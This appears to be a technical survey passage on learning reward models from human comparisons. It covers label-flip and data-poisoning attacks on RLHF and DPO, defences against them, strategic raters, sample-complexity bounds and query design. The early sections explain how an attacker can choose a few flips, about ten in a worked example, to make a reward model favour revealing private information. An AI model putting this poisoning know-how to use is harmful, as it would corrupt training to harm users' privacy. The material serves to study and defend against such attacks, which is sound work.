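A rater may understand a comparison and still give a false answer on purpose. Someone else may tamper with the labels after honest raters have given them. These errors are harder to handle than accidental ones because someone chooses which labels to falsify. A learner that still works when 20% of its labels are flipped at random can fail when an attacker chooses 1% of them to flip.

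### What an attacker can see and change

Work on this problem starts with a threat model, the computer security term for a description of what the opponent knows and can do. The simplest opponent can reverse up to $C$ labels in a data set of $N$ comparisons but cannot change the segments or answers being compared. If labels arrive during training, this opponent may see each honest label before deciding whether to reverse it. A stronger opponent can replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons, including their segments or answers.

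Another kind of attacker adds new comparisons without changing the existing ones. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this attacker knows the existing data and the training method, and can produce an answer with whatever features the attack requires. The attacker wants to steer training towards a particular policy while adding as few comparisons as possible.

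Raters can also misreport their preferences to get a policy that suits them. These strategic raters label only the pairs assigned to them and may answer honestly on most of those pairs. If they do, reversing all their labels, as TriTrust-PBRL does with a rater who is always wrong, would make more labels false than it corrected.

### Why chosen flips do more harm than random ones

Suppose a chatbot's reward is a weighted sum of two features, clarity and discretion, and its developers have 1,000 comparisons. In 980 of them, the two answers differ only in that one is a unit clearer, and raters prefer the clearer answer in 784. In the other 20, one answer reveals private information and the other doesn't, which counts as one unit of discretion. Raters prefer the discreet answer in 18. A Bradley-Terry fit gives clarity a weight of $\ln(784/196)$, or 1.39, and discretion $\ln(18/2)$, or 2.20.

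Ten random flips, or 1% of all labels, would usually change none of the 20 privacy comparisons. But if an attacker flips ten of the 18 labels that favour discretion, only 8 of the 20 still do. The weight becomes $\ln(8/12)$, or −0.41, and the reward model now gives higher scores to answers that reveal private information.

The gradient shows why this takes so few flips. Let $w$ be the weights and $v$ the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other one. An honest comparison contributes $-[1-\sigma(w\cdot v)]\,v$ to the gradient of the loss, and a flipped one contributes $\sigma(w\cdot v)\,v$. Flipping a comparison therefore shifts the gradient by $v$, whatever the weights are. When both weights are zero, the honest labels push the weight on clarity up with a strength of 294 and the weight on discretion with a strength of 8. Flipping a label that favours either feature reduces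 the corresponding push by 1, so an attacker needs 295 flips to reverse the weight on clarity but only 9 to reverse the weight on discretion. Random flips at any rate below one half would, on average, weaken both pushes in the same proportion and reverse neither.

### How much data an attacker must control

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study flips in DPO. They assume a log-linear policy, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines how likely each answer is. If $g$ is the gradient of the honest loss at the policy the attacker wants, the attacker needs at least

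$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips to reach it exactly, because $2\beta$ is the largest shift that one flip can produce. Some policies are out of reach, since the attacker can only use pairs that the data set already contains. Finding the smallest set of flips is also computationally hard in general. Yang, Xu and Lai derive conditions under which no set of $C$ flips can succeed. An attack is hardest when the two answers in each pair differ only slightly and different pairs differ in different ways, so that flips can't add up to a large shift in one direction.

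When a successful set of flips exists, it can be small. In tests on subsets of a public data set, the attacks needed 7 flips among 50 comparisons and 10 among 401. After retraining on the altered set of 50, the policy was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained policy as from the attack's target. However, the researchers chose the flips first and defined the target as the policy those flips would produce. The tests show that a computer can find such flips, but not how many an attacker with an independent goal would need.

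The numbers for added comparisons look much larger. For a chatbot that gives single answers, Nika and colleagues show that an attacker on ordinary RLHF can succeed with at most about

$$\frac{\lambda \lVert \omega \rVert^2 + 2N \lVert \omega \rVert}{0.28}$$

new comparisons, where $\omega$ contains reward weights that make the target policy the best one and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. If $\omega$ has length 1 and $\lambda$ is negligible, this is about seven new comparisons for every existing one.

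This is an upper limit on the number of comparisons the smallest successful attack needs, so an attacker might need far fewer. If the existing data already lead to the target policy, the attacker needs none. Yang, Xu and Lai say the result shows that attackers need to add data in proportion to the original data set, but an upper limit doesn't prove this. Nika and colleagues derive a minimum for DPO, but its formula subtracts the size of the existing data set. With enough existing data, the minimum falls below zero and no longer rules out any attack. Their conclusion that DPO resists distant targets better than RLHF depends on this minimum and has the same limitation.

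Part of the gap between flips and additions reflects a real difference in their effect. In the privacy example, turning the weight of 2.20 into −2.20 takes 16 flips, which leave 2 labels for discretion and 18 against. Doing the same with added labels takes 160, which leave 18 for discretion and 162 against. A flip removes an honest label as well as adding a false one. An added label also has less effect as the reward model comes to agree with it. At a weight of −2.20 it contributes only 0.1 to the gradient, while a flip always shifts the gradient by 1. The rest of the gap comes from comparing a guarantee that covers difficult targets with experiments whose targets the researchers knew to be achievable.

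### Limiting the weight of a comparison

One defence is to give less weight to comparisons on subjects about which the learner has little other evidence. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, apply this to an agent that receives one comparison per episode, between its latest behaviour and a fixed reference. An attacker sees each honest label and can flip up to $C$ of them. The weight of a comparison is

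$$\min(1,\ \chi/u),$$

where $\chi$ is a fixed threshold and $u$ measures how uncertain the learner is about the features on which the two behaviours differ. Leaving out constants, $u$ is about $1/\sqrt{m}$ once the learner has the equivalent of $m$ full-weight comparisons on a feature. If $\chi$ is 0.1 and $m$ is 4, the next comparison counts for a fifth of its normal weight. Once $m$ reaches 100, comparisons count in full.

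The learner sets each label's weight before receiving the label, so an attacker can't influence the weight by choosing a plausible false label. R³M and the filters described earlier instead react to labels that contradict the reward model. All the flipped labels together can add at most $\chi C$ to the learner's margin of error. However, honest labels about rare features, such as the 20 on privacy, also lose weight.

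Ni and Lai want the agent to avoid disasters, so they judge a policy by its average return in the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. They bound the regret, which here means the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ episodes:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The first term bounds the shortfall from learning from honest but variable labels. It doubles when the number of episodes $T$ quadruples, so its contribution per episode keeps falling. The second term is proportional to the number of flips and doesn't depend on $T$. The effect of a fixed number of flips on the bound per episode therefore shrinks as $T$ grows, but an attacker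 who can flip a fixed share of all labels can keep that bound from approaching zero.

The two terms are equal when $C = \sqrt{\alpha T}$. For 6,000 episodes and $\alpha = 0.2$, this is about 35 flips, or 0.6% of the labels, although the hidden constants could change that figure considerably. Flips also do more harm as $\alpha$ shrinks, because an error about a rare disaster has a large effect on the average of the worst episodes.

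In a small simulated task with these settings and 20 flips, the weighting reduced the final regret from about 5,400 to about 2,650. A method that ignored the possibility of tampering sometimes had even lower regret. It considered a narrower range of rewards, so caution added less to its regret, but with 80 flips the range excluded the true reward in all ten trials. The guarantee therefore adds regret even when the attack does little damage.

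### Trimming the comparisons that could do most harm

For DPO on a fixed data set, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, turn the fixed effect of a flip into a defence. Each comparison gets a score $s = \beta \lVert v \rVert$, the size of the shift that flipping it would cause. The score is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the label, so the defender can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. Hard trimming removes the $C$ comparisons with the highest scores, and soft trimming keeps them with reduced weights. After hard trimming, the gradient differs from that of honest DPO by at most

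$$B + \frac{C\,\delta}{N-C},$$

where $\delta$ is the highest remaining score. The second term is the harm that flips can still do. $B$ is the harm from discarding honest data, which the defence causes even if nobody attacks.

The researchers tested this on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, which they call a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. They measured how far each policy was from one trained on the honest labels. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the highest scores, this distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 with soft trimming and 0.018 with hard trimming. When the attacker aimed for a particular policy instead, trimming helped much less. The distance was 0.130 for DPO with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and 0.118 when hard trimming was added.

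The privacy example suggests why. Every pair differs by one unit, so all 1,000 comparisons have the same score, and trimming treats the 20 privacy comparisons like the rest. The score measures how large a shift a flip causes, but not how little honest evidence there is against that shift. Ni and Lai's weights account for this.

The defender must also know an upper limit on the number of flips. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence discards more honest data than necessary. In further tests on three data sets, the versions with a penalty came closer to the honest policy than ordinary DPO did when 20 to 30% of labels were false. At lower rates, the defence sometimes moved the policy further than the attack did.

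### Choosing a policy for the worst plausible reward

An agent that learns from fixed data can't collect new comparisons to correct a mistake. It can instead consider every reward that fits the data reasonably well, allowing for a given amount of tampering, and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable one:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r \in \mathcal R}\ J_r(\pi),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of plausible rewards and $J_r(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return under reward $r$. Suppose the plausible returns run from 1 to 9 for one policy and from 2.5 to 3.5 for another. The first has the higher midpoint, but this rule picks the second. An attacker can most easily inflate the estimated return of behaviour for which there are few comparisons, and that is where the range of plausible returns is widest. Ni and Lai's agent does the opposite and acts on the most favourable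 plausible reward, because it can try the behaviour and learn from the next label.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend this kind of caution to several agents that each have a reward of their own. They look for an equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy, and measure error by how much the agents could still gain in this way. An attacker may replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons. Leaving out constants and the number of agents, the error has these bounds:

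| Coverage | Error from tampering | Error from limited data |
|---|---|---|
| Full: the data represent every direction in feature space | Nearly $\varepsilon$ | $1/\sqrt N$ |
| Weaker: the data represent one equilibrium and one agent's departures from it | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | $1/\sqrt N$ |

If an attacker replaces 1% of the comparisons, the tampering term is about 0.01 with full coverage and 0.1 with weaker coverage, ignoring constant factors. Halving the term requires cutting the tampered share by half with full coverage and by three quarters with weaker coverage. Collecting more data doesn't reduce the term if the attacker still controls the same share.

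The algorithms behind both rows are too slow for practical use because finding an exact equilibrium is computationally intractable. Nika and colleagues therefore also give a faster algorithm that keeps the square-root rate but finds a looser kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their choices.

### Why the guarantees don't carry over to large reward models

All these guarantees assume that a weighted sum of fixed, known features describes the reward or the policy, and that tampering has a known limit. Ni and Lai also require an exact solution to each planning problem and untampered observations of how the environment responds to the agent.

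A large neural reward model meets few of these conditions. Its internal features change during training, so a defender can't calculate the effect of a flipped label in advance as a fixed vector. Yang, Xu and Lai show that for general policies the shift from a flip depends on the current parameters. A defender would also need a reliable set of plausible rewards, and nobody knows how to compute one for a network with billions of parameters. Nika and colleagues say they used linear rewards partly because they knew of no suitable method for fitting more general ones that is robust to corruption.

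The main experiments on trimming avoid this difficulty by describing each text with 384 numbers from a fixed network and training only the weights on those numbers. Yang, Xu and Lai also ran tests beyond this setting, which they call preliminary, using small networks. The experiments therefore don't show how much protection trimming would give a language model trained end to end.

### Raters who misreport to get their way

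Even raters who aren't malicious may give false labels to help their preferred answer win. In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred A to B and B to C, yet the Bradley-Terry fit put B first because its average win rate was 70%, compared with 60% for A. If slightly more than a third of that majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall below 60% and A would win. *Distributional Preference Learning* pointed out this incentive, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats data collection as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that give people no reason to lie.

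Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the goal as follows. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under rater $i$'s own reward. A method is strategyproof if

$$\mathbb E\big[J_i(\pi(\text{truth}_i, \text{others}))\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb E\big[J_i(\pi(\text{lie}_i, \text{others}))\big]$$

for every rater and every lie, whatever the other raters report. Honest labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the rater's true reward, while a dishonest rater answers according to a different one. A rater with a weak preference can exaggerate it, for example, by choosing the same side every time instead of 73% of the time.

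Suppose five raters judge whether a chatbot should add warnings to its answers. Adding them is worth −1 to each of four raters and +2 to the fifth, and leaving them out is worth the opposite. A method that averages the fitted rewards gets −0.4 for adding warnings, so the chatbot leaves them out and the group's total is 2. If the fifth rater gives false labels that make warnings appear worth 10 to them, the average rises to 1.2 and the chatbot adds warnings. The fifth rater gains, but the group's true total falls to −2.

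Taking the median instead of the average removes this incentive. The median is −1 however much the fifth rater exaggerates. But the median also gives no extra weight to strong preferences that are sincere. If warnings are worth −1 to each of three raters and +4 to each of the other two, including the warnings would give a total of 5. The median is still −1, so the chatbot leaves them out and the total is −5.

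Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with $m$ raters achieves at most $1/m$ of the best possible total in the worst case. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which says that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or choose only between two fixed options. The first kind of rule works badly when everyone else wants the opposite of what that voter wants, and the second when nobody values either option.

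Accepting manipulation isn't safe either. One existing method maximises cautious estimates of the group's total. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can reduce that total almost to zero by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to protect the worst-off rater, isn't strategyproof either.

The median works if the policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The problem then splits into separate two-way votes, in which nobody gains by voting against their own side. Kleine Buening and colleagues fit a separate reward to each rater's labels, take the median for each feature, and choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible median. Raters still have a small incentive to lie because the fitted rewards are uncertain. With $n$ labels per rater, the gain from lying is at most of the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$,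 times a factor that depends on how well that rater's comparisons cover all possible policies. Quadrupling the labels per rater halves this limit.

Under further assumptions, the loss in quality is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{d/m} + m\sqrt{d/n},$$

where the second term again includes a coverage factor. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. Doubling the number of raters without increasing the second term takes four times as many labels from each of them, or eight times as many in total. More raters also wouldn't help if 60% of them valued warnings at −1 and 40% at +4, because the median would stay at −1 while the average is 1. Features of real answers are seldom independent, since a more detailed answer, for instance, is usually longer.

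In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study how to combine people's rewards rather than how to estimate them from labels. They show that two rules are strategyproof when each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. One holds a separate vote on every decision the system will face and counts only which side each person is on. The other picks one person at random and follows that person's reward, so lying can hurt the liar but never help them. A single model can reproduce the average outcome of this lottery without a random draw.

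In the example with three raters at −1 and two at +4, voting gives a total of −5. The lottery adds warnings 40% of the time and gives an average total of −1, compared with 5 for the best policy. Both rules prevent exaggeration by ignoring how much more one person cares than another, but the best policy here depends on that information.

Payments are another way to encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two families of methods. VCG-style (Vickrey-Clarke-Groves) rules charge people for the loss that their reports cause others. Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to those of other raters, so it works without a known right answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. A payment also has to outweigh what the rater would gain by changing the policy, and for someone with a strong political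 or commercial interest in a widely used chatbot, that gain could far exceed the price of a label.

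## How many comparisons a large task needs

Even honest and careful raters can compare only a tiny part of what an agent might do in a large task. The Atari reward model of Christiano and colleagues receives four consecutive grey images of 84 by 84 pixels. Each of these 28,224 pixels can take 256 shades, which gives $256^{28{,}224}$ possible inputs, a number with about 68,000 digits. Raters answered 5,500 queries per game, each showing two clips of 25 steps, so they saw at most 275,000 inputs, about 0.5% of the agent's 50 million training steps. Almost all possible inputs look like static and would never appear in a game, but those that do appear are too many to label one by one.

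A learner that stored a separate reward for every input in a table would have no way to estimate rewards for inputs without labels. Tables require many comparisons even for small tasks. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes a table-based method whose guarantee requires a number of comparisons proportional to $h|S|^2|A|/\varepsilon^2$, where $h$ is the number of steps in an episode, $|S|$ the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ the permitted shortfall from the best policy. For a grid of 100 squares with four actions, ten steps and a shortfall of 0.1, this is 40 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

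The reward model must therefore generalise, which means scoring new inputs by the features they share with labelled ones. In a driving game, the features might be the car's speed and the number of cars it has overtaken. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, the learner has only $d$ weights to estimate, however many images the game can produce.

### The bound for known features

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the standard bound for this case. They assume that the features are known and fixed, that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. With $n$ comparisons, the error in the fitted weights is very likely to be at most of the order of

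$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{u}+e^{-u}},$$

where $u$ is a limit on the size of rewards and $\gamma$ is the link constant, explained below. The bound measures error in each feature according to how much the compared items differ in it.

The formula has a square root because labels vary at random, and the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels, and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Doubling the number of features doubles the labels needed for the same error. By this formula, a reward that used all 28,224 pixels as features would need about 1,900 times as many labels as one with 15 features.

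### Why large reward gaps are hard to measure

The link constant is the slope of the logistic curve at a gap of $u$, or how fast the choice probability changes with the gap. It is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. At a gap of 10, raters pick the worse item about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a thousand labels would probably all agree and couldn't distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 12. Estimating one gap with a standard error of 1 takes about 4 comparisons if the items are equally good, 10 if the gap is 2, and 22,000 if it is 10.

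The bound is more pessimistic than this calculation because it applies the smallest slope to every pair and puts it outside the square root. Taken literally, the bound implies that raising $u$ from 2 to 10 would multiply the number of labels needed by more than five million. Uniform flips with probability $e$ reduce the slope further, multiplying it by $1-2e$.

An agent that only has to choose the better of two answers doesn't need to measure a large gap between them precisely. But if the learner compares each answer only with a third, much worse one, it has to tell two large gaps apart. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that several methods make such comparisons, taking one answer from the current policy and the other from the starting model. Suppose the starting model's answer is worth 0 and two new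 answers are worth 8 and 10. The new answers win 99.97% and 99.995% of their comparisons with the old one. Each would need about 18,000 comparisons for the difference in win rates to reach twice its standard error, or more than five million if 10% of labels are random. Comparing the two new answers directly would take about five, even with the random labels.

Their method, SE-POPO, therefore keeps improving the opponent. It trains the policy for a fixed period against answers from one model, then uses the trained policy as the opponent for the next period. It also encourages the policy to try answers that might win more comparisons, instead of answers that might have a very high reward. Chen, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of samples SE-POPO needs grows as a power of the reward scale instead of exponentially, and report that it needed fewer samples than earlier methods in experiments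 with language models. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes later work that also measures regret in win probabilities to avoid the exponential term.

### What coverage adds

Accurate weights on average are not enough if the comparisons say little about what a good policy would do. Zhu and colleagues bound the policy's shortfall by multiplying the error above by a coverage term,

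$$\big\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi^* - v)\big\rVert.$$

Here $\bar\phi^*$ is the average feature vector of the best policy's actions, $v$ is a reference point such as the most common features in the data, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the compared items differ in each feature.

In the earlier privacy example, 980 of the 1,000 comparisons concerned clarity and 20 concerned discretion. If the best policy differs from typical answers by one unit of clarity, the coverage term is $1/\sqrt{0.98}$, or about 1. If it differs by one unit of discretion, the term is $1/\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 7, because so few of the comparisons concern discretion. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this dependence on $d$, $n$ and coverage by more than a constant factor across all tasks of this kind.

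Their upper bound applies to a cautious policy, one that does best under the least favourable plausible reward. A policy that maximises the fitted reward has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a task with four actions in which that policy falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are collected, while the cautious policy's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. This can happen when one action appears in only one comparison. If that action wins by luck or because the rater made a mistake, the fit gives it a very high reward, and more comparisons among the other actions do not correct the error.

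### Why the bound says little about neural networks

A neural network learns its features from the data, so it has no obvious counterpart to $d$. Using the number of adjustable parameters as $d$ would give a useless bound for a language model with billions of parameters and thousands of labels. Zhu and colleagues treat everything below the network's last layer as fixed, but they note that training on the comparisons also updated those layers in InstructGPT.

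Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, drop the assumption of known features and require only that the reward changes smoothly with the input. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, their bound on the shortfall is

$$\left(N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}\right)^{1/(3-2\alpha)}.$$

$N$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is now the number of values in the input, and $\beta$ measures smoothness. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how clearly raters prefer the best action to the others. It is close to 1 when near-ties are very rare and 0 when nothing is known about them.

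CartPole has five input values, counting the action. With $\beta = 1$, halving the bound takes 128 times as many comparisons when preferences are very clear, and about two million times as many when $\alpha$ is 0. For the Atari images, halving it takes $2^{28{,}226}$ times as many even with the clearest preferences. Yet Christiano and colleagues' networks learned Pong from a few thousand labels. The bound has to hold for every smooth reward on every possible image. Real game images vary in far fewer ways, and networks designed for images can use the structure those images share.

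Luo and colleagues' finding that clear preferences help is compatible with the problem of large reward gaps, because the two results concern different tasks. A large gap between the best action and the rest makes the best action easy to identify, even if the size of the gap remains uncertain. Large gaps make learning harder when the learner must infer a small difference between two good actions from the large gap between each of them and a bad one. Telling raters to sound more decisive wouldn't help in either case, since it would change the labels without changing the gaps.

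### Two million comparisons for chess, hundreds for robots

Historical counts measure different things, so the trade-off they seem to show between features and labels may not be real. The chess program in Wirth and colleagues' survey needed 2.12 million preferences for 15 hand-picked features, while the deep networks of 2017 learned simulated robot tasks from 700 comparisons without hand-picked features. The linear bound would suggest the opposite pattern.

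The chess preferences came from databases of professional games, in which commentators mark moves and positions with symbols for a strong move, a blunder or a slight advantage. A program turned these marks into pairs, so five positions with five different assessments give ten preferences from only five judgements. These preferences are plentiful but noisy, and pairs that share a position are not independent evidence. The 700 robot comparisons were separate queries, mostly chosen while the agent was learning.

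The two functions also differ in what they estimate. The chess function has to estimate how a game will end from a single position, since the program picks the move that leads to the best-rated position. The robot's reward model only has to score what is happening now, because reinforcement learning works out the consequences through practice. The reference rewards on the robot tasks were also simple, at most quadratic in the input values, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler method would have sufficed for those tasks alone. With the same general method, they used nearly eight times as many human labels for each Atari game as for each robot task.

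The amount of work in a human comparison varies. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as some earlier studies but used less than ten times as much human time, because their raters watched short clips instead of whole episodes. Past studies therefore don't establish how many labels it takes to replace a feature.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Asking raters only about informative pairs can save labels. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which their three reward models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random. Models trained on similar data can agree on the same wrong answer. They can also disagree about behaviour that no sensible policy would produce, where a rater's label is of little use.

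Expected information is a more exact criterion. It is the uncertainty in the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. If three models give segment 1 a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of winning, the label is expected to provide 0.35 bits of information about which model is right. If all three give 50%, it provides none, because they make the same prediction. When 20% of labels flip at random, the 0.35 bits fall to 0.12. A learner that ignores flips will overestimate the benefit of asking and give the answer too much weight. Filters such as RIME's also have difficulty detecting wrong labels on pairs where the models disagree.

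Learning more about the reward does not necessarily help improve the policy. Wirth and colleagues describe older methods for each goal. One method picks the pair whose label should most change the learner's beliefs about the best policy. Another compares the best episode so far with a new one, picking the new episode that should lead to the highest value once the rater has chosen between them. At the time of their survey, nobody had thoroughly compared all the available criteria.

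For a linear reward, Zhu and colleagues suggest picking the pair whose difference in features the existing data cover worst, a rule that follows directly from the bound. In the privacy example, the next query would concern discretion. The rule doesn't depend on earlier labels, so wrong ones can't affect it, but it may use labels on features that don't matter.

### Reusing experience and inventing labels

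PEBBLE reduces the number of labels needed by exploring first and by relabelling stored experience. An untrained robot mostly twitches and falls, so early clips look alike and comparing them provides little information. The initial exploration needs no labels and gives raters more varied clips to compare.

Christiano and colleagues used reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from recent behaviour and then discard it. PEBBLE keeps and relabels its experience, so a single new label can affect what the agent learns from thousands of past steps. Abdelkareem and colleagues consider the burden of this relabelling the method's main limitation. A wrong label spreads through the stored experience in the same way, as does a later correction. The spread of wrong labels may partly explain why PEBBLE often did poorly with mistaken raters in *B-Pref*.

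SURF builds on PEBBLE by using the reward model to label additional pairs. If the model is confident enough about which segment a rater would prefer, SURF adds the model's prediction to the training data as a pseudo-label. SURF also crops labelled segments at random, assuming that the preference still holds for the shorter versions. That assumption fails if, for example, a robot falls in the last few steps and the crop removes the fall.

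Pseudo-labels contain no new information about what the rater wants. They can make a mostly correct reward model more consistent, but they also reinforce its mistakes. If hidden errors have led the model to favour long answers, it will confidently label many more pairs in favour of the longer one. If 20% of labels are randomly flipped, a well-calibrated reward model never predicts a label with more than 80% confidence. If SURF required 95%, it would therefore accept pseudo-labels only from an overconfident model.

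### Rankings and ratings instead of pairs

A rater who orders several items gives more information than one who picks the better of two. The usual model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best of $K$ items, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an item with reward $r$ is proportional to $e^{r}$. With two items, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

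InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into all its pairs, so four answers gave six comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that this method works, but also that fitting the whole ranking makes better use of a large data set. The pairs are not independent, so if a rater misreads the best of seven answers and puts it last, six of the 21 pairs are wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite advice against asking people to rank more than about seven options.

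With ratings, the rater assigns each item on its own to a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". A rating can show that two items are both terrible, which a comparison can't. Christiano and colleagues tried learning from numerical scores. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better even though a script supplied exact scores, probably because the scale of the rewards varied widely. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

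*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) avoids the problem of scale by using only the order of the classes. At each training step, the paper's method, R4, takes one segment from every class and ranks the segments by the reward model's predicted returns. The loss is the average squared difference between these ranks and the rater's classes. If three segments belong to classes 1, 2 and 0 but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1+0+1)/3$, or 0.67. Ordinary ranks change in whole-number jumps, so they provide no gradient for training the network, and R4 uses a smooth approximation instead.

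Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with PEBBLE, SURF and two other methods on six simulated robot tasks, with scripted feedback and five runs per setting. R4 learned significantly faster than all the others on three tasks and reached higher final returns on four. Each method received the same number of labels, so a rater would have to watch twice as many segments for the methods that use pairs. But a rating on a four-point scale can carry up to two bits of information, while a comparison without ties can carry at most one, and the scripted ratings contained no errors. R4 also chose its segments differently and asked for more feedback early on. Without these two changes, it did about as well on two of the three tasks where they tested this.

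Eight people then rated segments from two tasks, giving 100 ratings per task. They used between 4 and 12 classes and often gave different ratings to segments with similar returns. R4 still clearly outperformed an earlier rating-based method and did only slightly worse than with scripted ratings. The participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they didn't make any comparisons, so the study can't show whether human ratings are better than human comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people found ratings less demanding, while Christiano and colleagues found comparisons more consistent.

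R4's proofs assume that every rating is correct, and its sampling makes some errors especially harmful. A few participants put only one segment in some classes. Because R4 takes a segment from every class at each step, it uses that segment every time, and a wrong rating for it affects every step. Ratings can also drift as a rater's standards change. This affects comparisons less because the rater sees both items together. R4 allows the classes to change during training, but it has no way to distinguish an improved agent from a more lenient rater.

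### More or cleaner comparisons for language models

A language reward model starts from a network that has already learned much about text, so comparisons are mainly needed to show which of its learned features matter. Two papers from 2025 suggest that adding comparisons helps with some judgements more than others. One of them, *WorldPM*, trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preferences from public forums. Detection of answers that seem better than they are improved steadily with more data and larger models. On questions with objectively correct answers, only the larger models improved, and on subjective preferences there was no clear trend. The last result is plausible if raters want different things, since more comparisons would then give a more precise estimate of the average preference without bringing that average closer to what any one rater wants.

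*Skywork-Reward-V2* put more emphasis on cleaning. Its developers assembled 40 million pairs, used verified human labels to guide language models in checking the rest, and trained on the 26 million pairs they kept. The models, with at most 8 billion parameters, led seven reward-model benchmarks when they came out. Based on their tests, the developers attributed the gains to the cleaning as well as the amount of data. This fits the earlier algebra, in which more labels reduce random error but leave a shared bias in place. However, the language models that check the pairs can have their own biases, and a reward model that agrees with a benchmark's labels may still not train a good policy.

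Few people outside the large developers can test how much human labels alone could achieve. At Lambert's minimum price of a dollar each, 26 million human comparisons would cost at least $26 million. The public data set of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements in *Distributional Preference Learning* has roughly 170,000 comparisons, and the Chatbot Arena data that Xing analysed has 57,477 votes. Public human data for robot tasks are even scarcer. Kharyal and colleagues released their data, about 1,300 ratings. They cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than their authors.

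## Learning a reward from images and long stretches of behaviour

Even with plenty of error-free comparisons, a reward model can fit every label and still reward the wrong thing. Each label records which segment the rater preferred, but not which moment or which of the many things on the screen mattered. When segments are long and every step is an image, many different rewards fit the same labels.

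### Which step earned the label

Credit assignment is the problem of tracing a result back to the steps that caused it. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the sum of the rewards in a segment, so a label gives every step in that segment the same training signal. Suppose a rater prefers a 50-step clip in which a robot arm presses a button to one in which the arm hangs still. If the reward model could set each step's reward separately, starting from zero, training would produce a gap of 2 between the clips' total rewards by raising every step of the first clip to 0.02 and lowering every step of the second to −0.02. The step in which the button goes down would get the same reward as the step in which the arm starts moving.

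A neural network gives similar steps similar rewards, so other comparisons can help to separate the rewards of individual steps, but only if those steps don't always appear together. Let $a$ be the reward for approaching the button and $p$ the reward for pressing it. Comparing clips that contain both with clips that contain neither determines only that $a + p = 2$. The values of $a$ and $p$ could be 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 2 and 0, and more labels of this kind would only measure the sum more precisely. With $a = 2$ and $p = 0$, the best policy is to repeatedly approach the button and back away without ever pressing it. To measure $p$, the rater has to compare a clip of an arm pressing the button with a clip of an arm stopping just short of it.

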